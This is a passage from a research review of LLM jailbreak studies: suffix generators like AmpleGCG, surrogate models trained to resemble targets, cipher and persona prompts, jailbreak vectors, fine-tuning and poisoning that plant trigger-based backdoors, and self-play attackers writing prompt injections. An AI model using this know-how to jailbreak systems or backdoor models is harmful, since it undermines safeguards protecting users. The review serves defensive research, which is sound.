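Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the success rate on GPT-4 more than tripled, from 6% (three requests) to 22% (11 requests). This is the only large difference in the table. The phrase did not raise either generator's success rate on the two GPT-4o models, so its benefit on GPT-4 may be partly luck. Without the phrase, AmpleGCG-Plus succeeded on three more requests than AmpleGCG on GPT-4, two more on GPT-4o-mini and one more on GPT-4o. Both generators still did far better on the GPT-4o models than AdvPrompter, which writes more fluent suffixes and reached 4% on each.

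The comparison on GPT models also can't show which change helped, because for these targets Kumar and colleagues added suffixes, tightened the filter and increased the number of training requests from 140 to 366 all at once.

They also tested a defence called circuit breakers, which retrains a model to divert its internal activations when they start to represent harmful content. When they applied it to Llama-2-7B-Chat, AmpleGCG-Plus failed on all 100 test requests, even with 200 attempts at each. It had succeeded on 95 of them against the undefended model.

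They then extended the test to all 520 AdvBench requests and unlocked ten. None of the ten was among the 100 test requests, and 318 of the other 420 were training requests, so the ten may show no breadth over requests. Kumar and colleagues take them as evidence that the defence still has gaps, and point out that 43 of the 65 suffixes that worked were not in the training data. That is fair, but the main result is that the defence stopped nearly everything, although the generator it faced was trained on the undefended model. An adaptive attacker would collect suffixes that work on the defended model and train on those, which Kumar and colleagues mention but did not try.

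### What a generator learns

If AmpleGCG learned to tailor suffixes to each request, as Liao and Sun believe, a generator that can't understand the request should do badly. Kumar and colleagues trained one version from random weights, so it had learned no language before seeing the suffixes. With 100 attempts, it unlocked 78% of 50 validation requests on Llama 2. A version that started from the ordinary pre-trained model and learned from the same data unlocked 93%, so knowing English helped, but most of the success did not depend on it.

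Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *SALSA*, trained a small network to generate suffixes without seeing the request. It was trained only on 1,686 GCG suffixes from searches on small Gemma, Qwen and Llama 3.1 models. With 100 attempts per request, the network got Llama-2-13b-chat to comply with 96% of 100 AdvBench requests. That model was not used to produce the training data. AmpleGCG-Plus, which does receive the request, reached 99%. The smaller generator also succeeded on 85% of the MaliciousInstruct requests under the same judge. Tailoring the suffix to the request is evidently unnecessary for most requests on a target like Llama 2, which fits the finding by Ball and colleagues that similarity between requests has little effect on whether a suffix carries over.

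Rajput and colleagues also varied the number of attempts, which shows how much of the 96% comes from repetition. The last column gives the success rate expected if attempts were independent, calculated from the 5% success rate of a single attempt.

| Attempts per request | Requests unlocked | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
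| 100 | 96% | 99% |

Repeated attempts alone would produce nearly all of the rise in success rate. The generator supplies different suffixes, each with a small chance of working on almost any request. The measured rates are lower than predicted at 50 and 100 attempts, which is expected if some requests are harder than others.

Whether the generator's suffixes are any better than its training data is a separate matter. Rajput and colleagues prove a simple bound on the difference:

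|G − T| ≤ D.

Here G is the average success rate of generated suffixes and T that of training suffixes. D measures the difference between the distributions of generated and training suffixes, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If D is 0.1, G and T differ by at most ten percentage points. Rajput and colleagues use this to argue that generated suffixes should work. But it also means that a generator that learned its training data perfectly would do exactly as well as suffixes drawn at random from the data. Their main comparisons don't include randomly drawn training suffixes, and neither do those of Liao and Sun or Kumar and colleagues. Without that baseline, we can't separate what the model learned from what the filtered data already contained.

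Transfer also seems to depend heavily on which models the training suffixes came from. Rajput and colleagues trained AmpleGCG-Plus on suffixes developed on Llama-2-13b-chat, and with 100 attempts, it jailbroke GPT-4o on 1% of requests. When they added suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco, the rate rose to 22%. Their own generator reached 45%, which they attribute to its training suffixes coming from three model families. That explanation is plausible but untested, because about three quarters of those suffixes came from one model and the generators differ in other ways.

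The AmpleGCG generators and Rajput and colleagues' network all learned from suffixes produced by GCG, and they write more suffixes of the same kind. Many of these suffixes are new, and they work on requests, and sometimes on models, that the training data did not cover. None of the experiments tested whether this training helps a model write other kinds of jailbreak, such as role-play, persuasion or conversations that escalate over several turns. Rajput and colleagues state that their generator can only represent patterns in its training suffixes. Liao and Sun note that the same method could use successful prompts from any kind of jailbreak, but they left that to later work.

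ADV-LLM comes closest to an exception, because its suffixes are more readable than GCG's. But the change of style began with Sun and colleagues, who wrote the opening of those suffixes by hand and had the model continue from there. Training a generator to imitate recorded suffixes does not reward it for producing other kinds. Reinforcement learning rewards any prompt that succeeds, so it can at least encourage an attacker model to move beyond them.

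## Stand-in models trained to resemble the target

Besides training a model to write attacks, an attacker can try to improve the surrogate. Zou and colleagues (2023) suggested that suffixes developed on Vicuna worked on the GPT models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. If so, training a surrogate on a target's answers should make attacks developed on it transfer better, even if those answers are unrelated to jailbreaks. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* and found that such training did improve transfer.

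### Measuring similarity on harmless prompts

Angell and colleagues first looked for what predicts jailbreak transfer between unmodified models. They used 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The jailbreaks came from the StrongREJECT benchmark, which applies 33 attacks to 313 harmful requests for a total of 10,329 prompts. The attacks include suffixes, role-play, persuasion and ciphers. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

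A prompt's strength is its average score over ten answers from the source model, the model on which the attacker develops or selects the prompt. Its success is its highest score over ten answers from the target. If nine answers score 0 and one scores 0.8, those scores would give a strength of 0.08 on the source model but a success of 0.8 on the target. Such gaps are common. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores of the ten answers ranged from 0 to 1.

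Comparing the models' internal representations is harder because their activations differ in size and layout. Angell and colleagues got around this by comparing which prompts each model treats as alike. They gave each model 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the end of each one, about four fifths of the way through the model's layers. For every instruction, they then listed the 100 others with the closest activations. For an instruction about baking bread, for example, one model's list might consist mostly of other recipes, and another's might include any request for numbered steps. The similarity of two models is

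similarity = links found in both models ÷ links found in at least one,

where a link connects an instruction to one of its 100 neighbours. If two models agree on 50 of every 100 neighbours, they share 50 links out of 150, and their similarity is 0.33. Lists drawn at random would agree on about one neighbour in 100. Angell and colleagues used harmless instructions so that the measure would not depend on how the models refuse.

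### What similarity predicted

For each pair of models, they calculated how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. Their measure is the probability that a prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source model than a prompt that failed, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They averaged this measure over the two directions of transfer.

No pair with very similar representations had a low score, but some dissimilar pairs also had high scores. The relationship was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, which leaves 15 pairs. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) called the overall correlation loose and said that similarity might be a proxy for something else.

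Model family may be one factor. Models from the same family were more similar to each other, probably because developers often train them on the same data or train the smaller ones on the larger ones' answers. Shared ancestry also seems to help attacks transfer. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that prompts developed on a pretrained model transferred better to models fine-tuned from it than prompts developed on unrelated models did.

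The score can also be high when few jailbreaks transfer. If only ten of the 10,329 prompts work on a target, and those ten are the strongest on the source model, the score is a perfect 1. This part of the study therefore shows more about whether an attacker can predict which prompts will transfer than about how many will.

A listener at Angell's talk raised a more basic objection. A Llama model would represent harmless prompts in almost the same way before and after refusal training, but it would refuse harmful requests only after the training. Angell replied that harmless prompts are a weak way to measure the relevant similarity, so finding a correlation with them is all the more impressive. That is a reasonable defence of the correlation, but Angell did not dispute the counterexample, which shows that similarity on harmless prompts can't guarantee that two models have the same safeguards.

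### Training the surrogate on harmless answers

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues changed it. They trained a surrogate to imitate a target from another family, and did this for three pairs:

| Target | Surrogate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 2.5 14B |

Angell and colleagues trained the surrogate on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and on 5,120 refusals of plainly harmful requests. The surrogate had generated the refusals itself before training. The researchers included them because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the data are harmless. The data contained no jailbreaks and none of the target's answers to harmful requests.

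The surrogates became more similar to their targets, mostly early in training. For Gemma and Qwen 14B, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models shared about 44 of every 100 neighbours before training and about 59 after. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. These are large changes, given that similarity rarely exceeded 0.5 between any two of the original 20 models.

Angell and colleagues then measured transfer with the fixed set of 10,329 prompts. They kept the prompts whose strength on the surrogate exceeded a threshold, varied from 0.5 to 0.9, and averaged those prompts' success on the target. For all three pairs and at every threshold, the average was higher after training than before, with larger gains at the higher thresholds. They plot these gains but don't state them as numbers, so the result is better evidence that the effect exists and is consistent than of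 its size.

In this test, training made the surrogate a better filter for a fixed set of attacks, but it didn't make any individual prompt more effective. The prompts and the target stayed the same, so training could change only which prompts were above the threshold on the surrogate. Suppose 40 of 100 prompts work on the target. The original surrogate selects 50 prompts, of which 20 work, a success rate of 40%. The trained surrogate selects 30, of which 18 work, or 60%. The attacker makes fewer failed attempts with the trained surrogate but finds two fewer working prompts.

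Developing new attacks on the surrogate is a stronger test because the surrogate then affects what the prompts say. Angell and colleagues ran a variant of GCG on each surrogate before and after training and tried the resulting suffixes on the target. Suffixes from the trained surrogate transferred better at every threshold, and larger models improved most. They again plot the gains without giving numbers. They also used the best checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) from each training run and don't explain how they chose it. If they chose it by how well attacks transferred, the plots overstate the gain.

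Angell and colleagues tried only one kind of fresh attack, on three pairs of models and with one training set-up. The targets were open models that are now several generations old, and it is unclear whether the effect would be as reliable against a current commercial system with filters around the model. The researchers expect the problem to persist. They argue that developers can't fix it by strengthening safeguards inside the model, and recommend separate classifiers that check inputs and outputs. Their experiments only partly support the claim about internal safeguards, because they did not test whether stronger ones would reduce the gain from imitation.

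### The control that attack data need

In these experiments, transfer improved even though the surrogate was not trained on any adversarial prompts. If researchers fine-tune a surrogate on jailbreaks and the target's answers to them, and attacks developed on it then transfer better, the improvement may have little to do with the jailbreaks in the training data. The surrogate may have become more like the target.

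To isolate the effect of the jailbreak data, the researchers need a second copy of the surrogate, trained on the same number of the target's answers to harmless prompts. Suppose attacks from the untrained surrogate succeed on 10% of requests, those from the copy trained on harmless answers on 25%, and those from the copy trained on jailbreaks on 30%. Training on jailbreaks then raises the success rate by 20 percentage points over the untrained surrogate, but 15 of those points can be gained without jailbreak data.

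Angell and colleagues' result would be more convincing with a different control, because they compare each surrogate only with itself before training. Training may have made the surrogate harder to jailbreak, since about 9% of the data were refusals. Fewer prompts would then exceed the threshold, and those would tend to be unusually strong ones that work on many models. Attacks would appear to transfer better even if the surrogate had become no more like the target. There is some precedent for this: suffixes transferred better from the more resistant Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2.5 than the other way round. Training another copy of the surrogate on the same refusals, but with harmless answers from an unrelated model, would separate the two explanations.

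A model's harmless answers may also carry more information about it than they seem to. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) study subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's harmless answers also picks up that model's undesirable traits. They describe the existing evidence as qualitative. To measure the effect, they set out to alter two models' activations to different degrees and train other models on their harmless answers. If a surrogate can pick up a target's weaknesses this way, the gain that Angell and colleagues found may come from something narrower than a general similarity in how the two models represent text. Whatever the mechanism, a control trained on harmless data would still show what an attacker can gain without attack data.

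Meade and colleagues' imitation of Llama 2 was much easier to jailbreak with suffixes than the original. An attack that works on an imitation may therefore depend on a weakness that the target doesn't have.

### Why persona prompts transferred more often than ciphers

In the ICLR 2026 version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell and colleagues report that persona prompts transferred far more often than ciphers. A persona prompt makes the request in ordinary language but gives it a more acceptable speaker or purpose, such as a researcher who needs the answer for teaching. A cipher changes the text itself, for example by encoding it or removing its vowels.

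Their explanation is that models represent ordinary language in similar ways, so wording that makes a request seem acceptable to one model will probably have the same effect on another. Whether a cipher works depends on traits that another model may not share, such as how well the model learned to read that encoding and whether its safety training covered encoded text.

Angell described a simpler problem in his talk. A cipher can obscure a request so thoroughly that the model doesn't understand it. In his example, a model received a malware request written without vowels and gave ordinary advice about connecting to another computer. The model did not refuse, but a judge that checks whether the answer is harmful and useful would count the attack as a failure.

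This suggests that ciphers may transfer badly because models differ in ability as well as in representation. A cipher succeeds only if the target can decode the request and then fails to recognise it as harmful. Suppose half of all targets can decode a given cipher and 40% of those comply. The cipher succeeds on 20% of all targets, even though it works on the targets that can decode it as often as a persona prompt with a 40% success rate. Researchers could check this by giving each target harmless text in the same cipher and then comparing attacks only on the targets that can read it.

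The pattern is probably real, because Xu and colleagues also found the lowest average transfer for a cipher method. But Angell and colleagues describe their analysis of attack types as qualitative, and a difference in ability would also produce the pattern they attribute to shared representations.

### When internal attacks fail to transfer

All these attacks change the text of the prompt. An attacker with access to a model's internals can also change its activations directly. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (October 2025) that changes to the input can transfer to other models, but changes to the internal representation do not unless the two models' representations line up geometrically.

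They begin with a simplified model that turns an input into a list of numbers r, its representation, and then computes an output w·r, where w is a fixed list of weights. An attack that adds δ to the representation changes the output by

w·δ.

A second model computes exactly the same output for every input but stores its representations in different coordinates. If Q is the rotation that relates the two sets of coordinates, the same attack changes the second model's output by

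w·(Qδ).

For example, if w and δ are both (1, 0), the attack raises the first model's output by 1. If Q is a quarter turn, Qδ is (0, 1), so the second model's output doesn't change. But an attack on the input text would have the same effect on both models, because they always give the same output for the same text.

With more dimensions, a chance match becomes very unlikely. Gupta and colleagues consider the most effective attack of a given size and show that, for a random rotation in H dimensions, its effect on the second model, as a fraction of its effect on the first, averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√H. Half the time, the attack would push the second model in the wrong direction. Llama 3 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, so the standard deviation would be about 1.6%.

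Real models are not exact rotations of each other, so Gupta and colleagues also ran experiments on ten image classifiers, which they trained with the same design and data but different random starting points. Small changes to an image that fooled one classifier often fooled the others, but changes to the internal representation rarely did.

For language models, they used soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that the attacker inserts where the model would normally receive the numbers for words. A soft prompt doesn't have to correspond to any text. They developed soft prompts on each of eight models and tried them on others that used lists of the same length. The soft prompts could jailbreak the models they were developed on, with varying success, but mostly failed to increase harmful output from other models.

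Gupta and colleagues relied on the 2023 suffix results for comparison, a generous estimate of how well text attacks transfer, rather than running a text attack on the same eight models. They did run one on models that accept both images and text. Suffixes developed on two such models at a time succeeded on 0% to 100% of requests on the other 14, and tended to work better where the underlying language model came from the same family.

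A later version of the study, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, reports that aligning the representation spaces of language models restored the transfer of internal attacks. This fits Angell and colleagues' finding that making models more similar helps attacks transfer, but the two groups define similarity differently. Rotating a model's representations leaves the distances between prompts unchanged, so every prompt keeps the same 100 neighbours. Two models could therefore score 1 on Angell and colleagues' similarity measure even if no soft prompt worked on both.

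The studies also give different explanations for why text attacks transfer. Angell and colleagues attribute it to shared representations. According to Gupta and colleagues, the models only need to respond to text in similar ways, even if they represent it differently. This second explanation more easily accounts for the pairs in the 20-model study that had good transfer despite dissimilar representations. The imitation experiment can't show which explanation is right, because training a surrogate on a target's answers makes both its behaviour and its representations more like the target's.

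Angell and colleagues also trained one Llama model on another's answers, but similarity hardly changed. If attacks transferred better after this training anyway, similar behaviour would be the better explanation, but the paper doesn't report transfer for these runs.

### Similar shifts from different jailbreaks

Shared representations could also matter within a single model, if different types of jailbreak work in the same way. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery looked for such a common mechanism in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (EACL, 2026), which covers 26 types of jailbreak, including role-play, distracting extra tasks and restrictions on writing style. Ball's work with Hasrati and others dealt only with suffixes.

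For each type of jailbreak that worked, they compared the model's activations on harmful requests with and without the jailbreak. The average difference is that type's "jailbreak vector", the direction in which it shifts the activations. In four models with fairly weak safeguards, vectors for different types pointed in broadly similar directions. Their average cosine similarity was between 0.49 and 0.66, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Vectors for an unsuccessful jailbreak (translating the request into Italian) and for happiness were much less similar to the rest.

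They then tested whether the common direction matters by subtracting a jailbreak vector from the model's activations as it answered jailbreak prompts that had previously succeeded. They tried the vector for each jailbreak type on prompts of every type. The table gives the percentage of prompts that still succeeded.

| Model | Random vector subtracted | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Jailbreak vector without its harmfulness part |
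|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66 | 2 | 48 |
| Vicuna 7B | 57 | 2 | 40 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 61 | 0.1 | 30 |
| MPT 7B | 71 | 5 | 7 |

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery found that subtracting a vector derived from one type of jailbreak stopped nearly all the others, including GCG suffixes, whose unreadable text has nothing obvious in common with a role-play prompt. Random vectors of the same length were far less effective, so disturbing the model isn't enough to explain the result. Damage to the model may still explain some of the effect, particularly for Qwen, whose accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by 16 percentage points when they subtracted a vector.

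The last column covers a test of what the vectors share. The researchers found a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests and removed it from each jailbreak vector before subtracting the vector. This made the vectors much less effective on three of the four models, so a large part of the common shift seems to be that jailbreaks make a request look less harmful to the model. That can't be the whole mechanism, because the vectors still did better than random ones after the removal, and on MPT the removal made almost no difference. The jailbreaks that reduced apparent harmfulness the most were also not the ones with the highest success rates.

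The three lines of work are compatible if models learn to recognise harmful requests from similar features of text but each model represents that recognition in its own coordinates. The same persona prompt could then weaken recognition in several models, although a jailbreak vector copied from one model to another would probably have no effect. A shift common to different types of jailbreak would also give attackers and defenders some reason to hope that training on one type will help with others, and some defences try to exploit such a shift.

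But Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery compared types of jailbreak within each model and did not test transfer between models. They tested the better-defended Llama models with only two or three types, because few others worked. They also left out two standard encodings, base64 and ROT13, so their evidence for a common shift has little bearing on ciphers. Angell and colleagues found that cipher attacks were much less likely to transfer than persona prompts.

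## Models fine-tuned on jailbreak prompts with harmful answers

Models learn to comply when they are trained on jailbreak prompts with harmful answers instead of the refusals used for defence. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how harmful models become after such training and found that it depends heavily on how the user then prompts them.

Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all since superseded, and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Most of the training data was harmless. The rest paired harmful requests with detailed answers, usually with a jailbreak added to the request. They then gave each model 60 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, and GPT-4o-mini again scored the harmfulness of every answer from 0 to 1. The average score is not an attack success rate, because a model that gives mediocre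 answers to every request can score the same as one that answers half of them well.

The most effective jailbreaks raised the average to 0.8 or more. Several published jailbreaks that need no fine-tuning stayed below 0.6 on the unaltered models, though Murphy and colleagues gave each only one attempt per request, and at least one of those methods relies on repeated attempts. Fine-tuning mostly left other abilities intact. Three of the four OpenAI models tested on general knowledge did about as well as before.

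### With and without the jailbreak

A high score could come from the training, the jailbreak in the test prompt, or both together. Murphy and colleagues separated these causes on GPT-4, using a jailbreak that gives reasons to comply.

| | Asked plainly | Asked with the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on harmful answers without the jailbreak** | Mostly refuses (0.03 to 0.06) | More harmful than when asked plainly |
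| **Trained on harmful answers with the jailbreak** | Little effect | Most harmful (0.36 to 0.45) |

The scores are from models whose training data was 0.5% harmful examples, and the ranges cover three checkpoints. Murphy and colleagues plot the other two results and describe them in words, without stating the numbers.

Adding the jailbreak to the test requests had almost no effect on GPT-4 trained only on harmless data, changing the average score by at most 0.01. Training on the jailbreak also had little effect unless the test requests included it, in which case the score rose substantially.

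This is why Murphy and colleagues liken the jailbreak to a backdoor, a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Someone who tested the last model in the table with only plain harmful requests could conclude that it was safe. The model likely behaves this way because the harmful answers in training always followed the same wording, so it could learn to comply when it saw that wording and otherwise behave as before.

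This jailbreak is only partly like a backdoor. A pure backdoor trigger has no effect on a model that wasn't trained on it, but this jailbreak also made GPT-4 more harmful when the model had been trained on harmful answers without the jailbreak.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, deliberately built backdoors of this kind. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase and to refuse those that didn't. The model still refused plain requests, which is unsurprising because half of its harmful training requests were plain ones followed by refusals. It also generally refused when the prompt contained a phrase that resembled the trigger. This is better evidence that the damage was narrow, because the training examples they describe did not include lookalike phrases. The data Murphy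 and colleagues describe included no refusals, so GPT-4 apparently learned to treat plain requests differently without training examples that showed the difference.

### Which jailbreaks did the most damage

Murphy and colleagues compared four kinds of added text: meaningless triggers, harmless instructions about style, requests for an answer in a cipher or a less common language, and arguments that set the model's helpfulness against its safety training. The arguments produced the highest scores on nearly every model, but GPT-4 was an exception. The table shows GPT-4's results with 0.5% harmful examples and the same added text in training and testing.

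| Text added to the request | Requests refused | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88–95% | 0.03–0.06 |
| Irrelevant statement | 68–69% | 0.22–0.25 |
| Cipher | 40–53% | 0.20–0.26 |
| Argument for complying | 41–52% | 0.36–0.45 |
| Instruction to be neutral | 26–39% | 0.46–0.55 |

The instruction to be neutral scored 0.10 higher than the argument for complying at each checkpoint, but with one prompt of each kind and 60 requests, that gap could be chance. The evidence is stronger that text which is not a jailbreak can make this training much more damaging. GPT-4o scored about 0.35 after training on harmful answers with nothing added, and 0.7 or more when a style instruction accompanied the requests in both training and testing. The effect was inconsistent on Llama and Qwen, and Murphy and colleagues say they can't fully explain it.

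GPT-4 refused about as rarely with the cipher as with the argument for complying, but it scored lower with the cipher because it answered badly in cipher and its answers were less convincing. A model that handles ciphers better might therefore score higher after the same training.

Across models, the jailbreaks that worked best without fine-tuning also tended to do the most damage when researchers fine-tuned models on them. If this holds up, developers could use prompt tests that take little compute to identify which kinds of training data to guard against first. But few of the jailbreaks had much effect without fine-tuning, so the correlation rests on a small number of informative cases.

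### Share or number of harmful examples

Models generally became more harmful as the share of harmful examples grew. When Murphy and colleagues raised that share from 2% to 100%, the average score rose by about 0.5 for Gemini 1.5 Flash but only by 0.1 to 0.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose score was already close to the maximum.

A larger share of harmful examples did not always make the jailbreak matter more. Training and testing GPT-4 with the jailbreak, rather than without it, made a difference of 0.32 to 0.39 when 0.5% of the examples were harmful and 0.24 to 0.51 when 2% were. With enough harmful data, training Llama and Qwen did about equal damage with or without a jailbreak. For these models, the jailbreak mainly reduced the amount of harmful data needed to do that damage.

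The share of harmful examples in the training set may also be the wrong measure. In those tests on Llama and Qwen, the training set was always the same size, so the share and the number of harmful examples rose together. Souly and colleagues varied them separately and found that the number mattered far more. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly weakened the backdoor, and they found the same pattern on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A developer who accepts a data set because only a tiny fraction of it looks harmful is therefore relying on the less informative measure.

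Larger models may need less exposure to harmful data to learn harmful behaviour. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series on data with a small harmful share in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, an early version of which contained the first jailbreak-tuning experiment. Larger models generally picked up the harmful behaviour faster, though the Gemma 2 series seemed to show the reverse.

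### How far the damage spread

The damage extended to new requests. The 60 test requests came from a different collection than the training examples and covered six categories of harm. The worst-affected models answered nearly all the requests in detail. Murphy and colleagues tested only question answering, not models that act as agents.

There is much less evidence about new types of attack. Murphy and colleagues tested models trained on a jailbreak with that same jailbreak and, in the GPT-4 comparison, with plain requests. They did not test whether training a model on an argument for complying also makes it more vulnerable to ciphers or role-play. The low scores on plain requests and the results with lookalike triggers suggest that the damage depends largely on the trained wording. Training on harmful answers without any jailbreak had a broader effect in this respect, since it made GPT-4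 more vulnerable to a jailbreak absent from its training.

The researchers attacked the same models they had fine-tuned, so none of these experiments is evidence of transfer. Most of the jailbreaks had only a limited effect even on the original versions of those models.

### Harmless data can also weaken refusal

Models can lose much of their tendency to refuse without any adversarial training data. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, fine-tuned five models on sets of 1,000 harmless requests and answers. One set was a random selection from an ordinary instruction data set. For two others, a language model rewrote the answers in a uniform style, as poems in one set and point by point in the other, and GPT-4 filtered out harmful content. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered after fine-tuning, which was zero for all five models beforehand.

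| Training data | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random harmless answers | 20.2 | 21.9 | 12.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Poems | 14.2 | 12.3 | 0.09 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Point-by-point answers | 80.4 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 75.2 | 72.7 |

The 0.09% for GPT-3.5 is probably a misprint for about 9%, because the model's average harmfulness rating is too high for so few harmful answers. Whichever figure is right, point-by-point answers removed most refusals on every model, while random harmless data barely affected the two newest ones.

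Zhao and colleagues argue that a model can overlearn a dominant style, weakening its safety training. The poems don't fully fit this explanation, because they were just as uniform but did less damage than random data on both Llama models. A strong, consistent style can be enough to weaken refusal, but some styles evidently weaken it much more than others.

Part of the reason may be how the answers begin. Safety training mostly affects the first few tokens, and a model that has learned to open every answer with a numbered point leaves no room there for a refusal. But a poem doesn't normally open with a refusal either, so this can't be the full explanation. Zhao and colleagues found the same contrast without fine-tuning. Llama 2 complied with 68% of harmful requests when a suffix induced point-by-point answers, and with none when a suffix induced poems.

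Their results also suggest that when a model refuses less after training on jailbreaks, some of the drop could come from the format of the answers or from fine-tuning itself. Murphy and colleagues partly addressed this by training Llama and Qwen on their harmless data alone, which had only a limited effect. They did not train on harmless answers with the same openings and layout as the harmful ones, which would be a closer control.

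### The missing test of transfer

An attacker might hope that a model fine-tuned on jailbreak prompts and harmful answers would make a better surrogate. No known published study develops attacks on such a model and then tests them on models that haven't been fine-tuned this way, with or without a control.

The closest experiments trained surrogates on a target's own answers, not on jailbreak prompts with harmful answers. *LoFT* (2023) used answers to questions similar to the harmful requests, and attack success was higher than with a surrogate without this training, by 39 percentage points on ChatGPT, 7 on GPT-4 and 0.5 on Claude. Angell and colleagues later improved transfer using the target's answers to harmless prompts, so LoFT's gains may not have depended on how close its questions were to harmful ones. *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring* (Mu,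 He and colleagues, 2024) compared equal amounts of harmless, safety-related and mixed data, and none was consistently best against GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini.

Such a surrogate may not help much in finding jailbreaks that work on other models. It would be easier to jailbreak, so a search could stop at suffixes too weak for a better-defended model, as may have happened with the Vicuna suffixes that failed on Llama 2. If the training has also created a backdoor, the search might rediscover its trigger, which would have no special effect on a model without that backdoor. Training on harmful answers taken from the target might still help by making the surrogate more like the target.

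A convincing test would need four copies of the surrogate model: one not fine-tuned, one fine-tuned on harmless data, one on harmful requests and answers, and one on the same harmful data with jailbreaks added. If attacks from the last two copies transferred equally well, adding the jailbreaks would not have improved transfer.

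## GPT-Red and other attackers trained by reinforcement learning

AmpleGCG learned by imitating suffixes that had already worked, whereas an attack generator trained by reinforcement learning learns from the scores of its own attacks. It writes an attack, the target model answers, and a judge scores the result. Training then makes the generator more likely to write attacks like those that scored above average, whatever kind they are.

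Suppose a generator writes 900 suffixes and 100 role-play prompts, and 18 of the suffixes (2%) and 30 of the role-play prompts (30%) work. A generator that imitates a fixed set of suffixes will keep writing suffixes, but one that learns from reward will shift towards role-play.

Reward can also narrow the generator's range. If role-play works best, the generator may end up writing only role-play attacks. It may also learn to exploit the judge. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) report that this happened more often in early tests with only one goal and a simple automatic detector as the judge. The attacks in those tests also tended to be less complex.

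### Training attacker and defender together

Self-play is one remedy for this narrowing. The target trains alongside the attacker, so a trick stops earning reward once the target learns to resist it, and the attacker has to find another.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues tried this on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a year before OpenAI published its much larger version. The same model rewrites a request as the attacker, then answers the rewritten prompt as the defender. A separate classifier decides who won. Half of the requests are harmless, and the attacker also earns reward if the defender refuses one of these, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

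In its simplest form, the game has one score r for each answer, which the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower:

min over attackers, max over defenders, of the average r.

A plain refusal scores 0 and a harmful answer scores below 0. Liu and colleagues prove that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, no prompt can get an answer scoring below 0. If such a prompt existed, the attacker would use it, and the defender would then do better by refusing. They acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach this equilibrium exactly, and "safe" here only means whatever the judge scores as safe.

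In their experiments, an attacker trained alone against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86% of its attacks. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 known tactics, so these percentages measure variety among known tactics and don't show whether the attacker found new ones.

Self-play also produced better defenders than training on a fixed set of attacks, though not on every test. On adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, Qwen 2.5 14B gave harmful answers to 74% before either kind of training, 51% after training on fixed attacks and 37% after self-play. The training requests came from the same collection, in plain form. On a set of role-play prompts from elsewhere, the model gave harmful answers to about 10% after either kind of training.

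The attacker had only one message in which to succeed, and the defenders' resistance to single-message attacks carried over only weakly to longer conversations. X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns, succeeded against the three Qwen models 76% to 88% of the time before self-play and 62% to 80% afterwards.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an attacker it had trained by self-play on a far larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that they started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. They call this the largest documented safety training run.

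GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections, which come in two forms. A direct injection is a user message that conflicts with higher-priority instructions, usually the developer's. An indirect injection is text meant to take over an AI agent, placed in an email, web page or other material that the agent reads while working for someone else.

In each round of training, GPT-Red receives a goal, such as making an agent leak private data, and a place to put its text, such as one search result. It can try drafts on the defender, see the results and revise them, but only the final version counts. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works and changes only what a real attacker could change. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task, so it gains little by stopping work.

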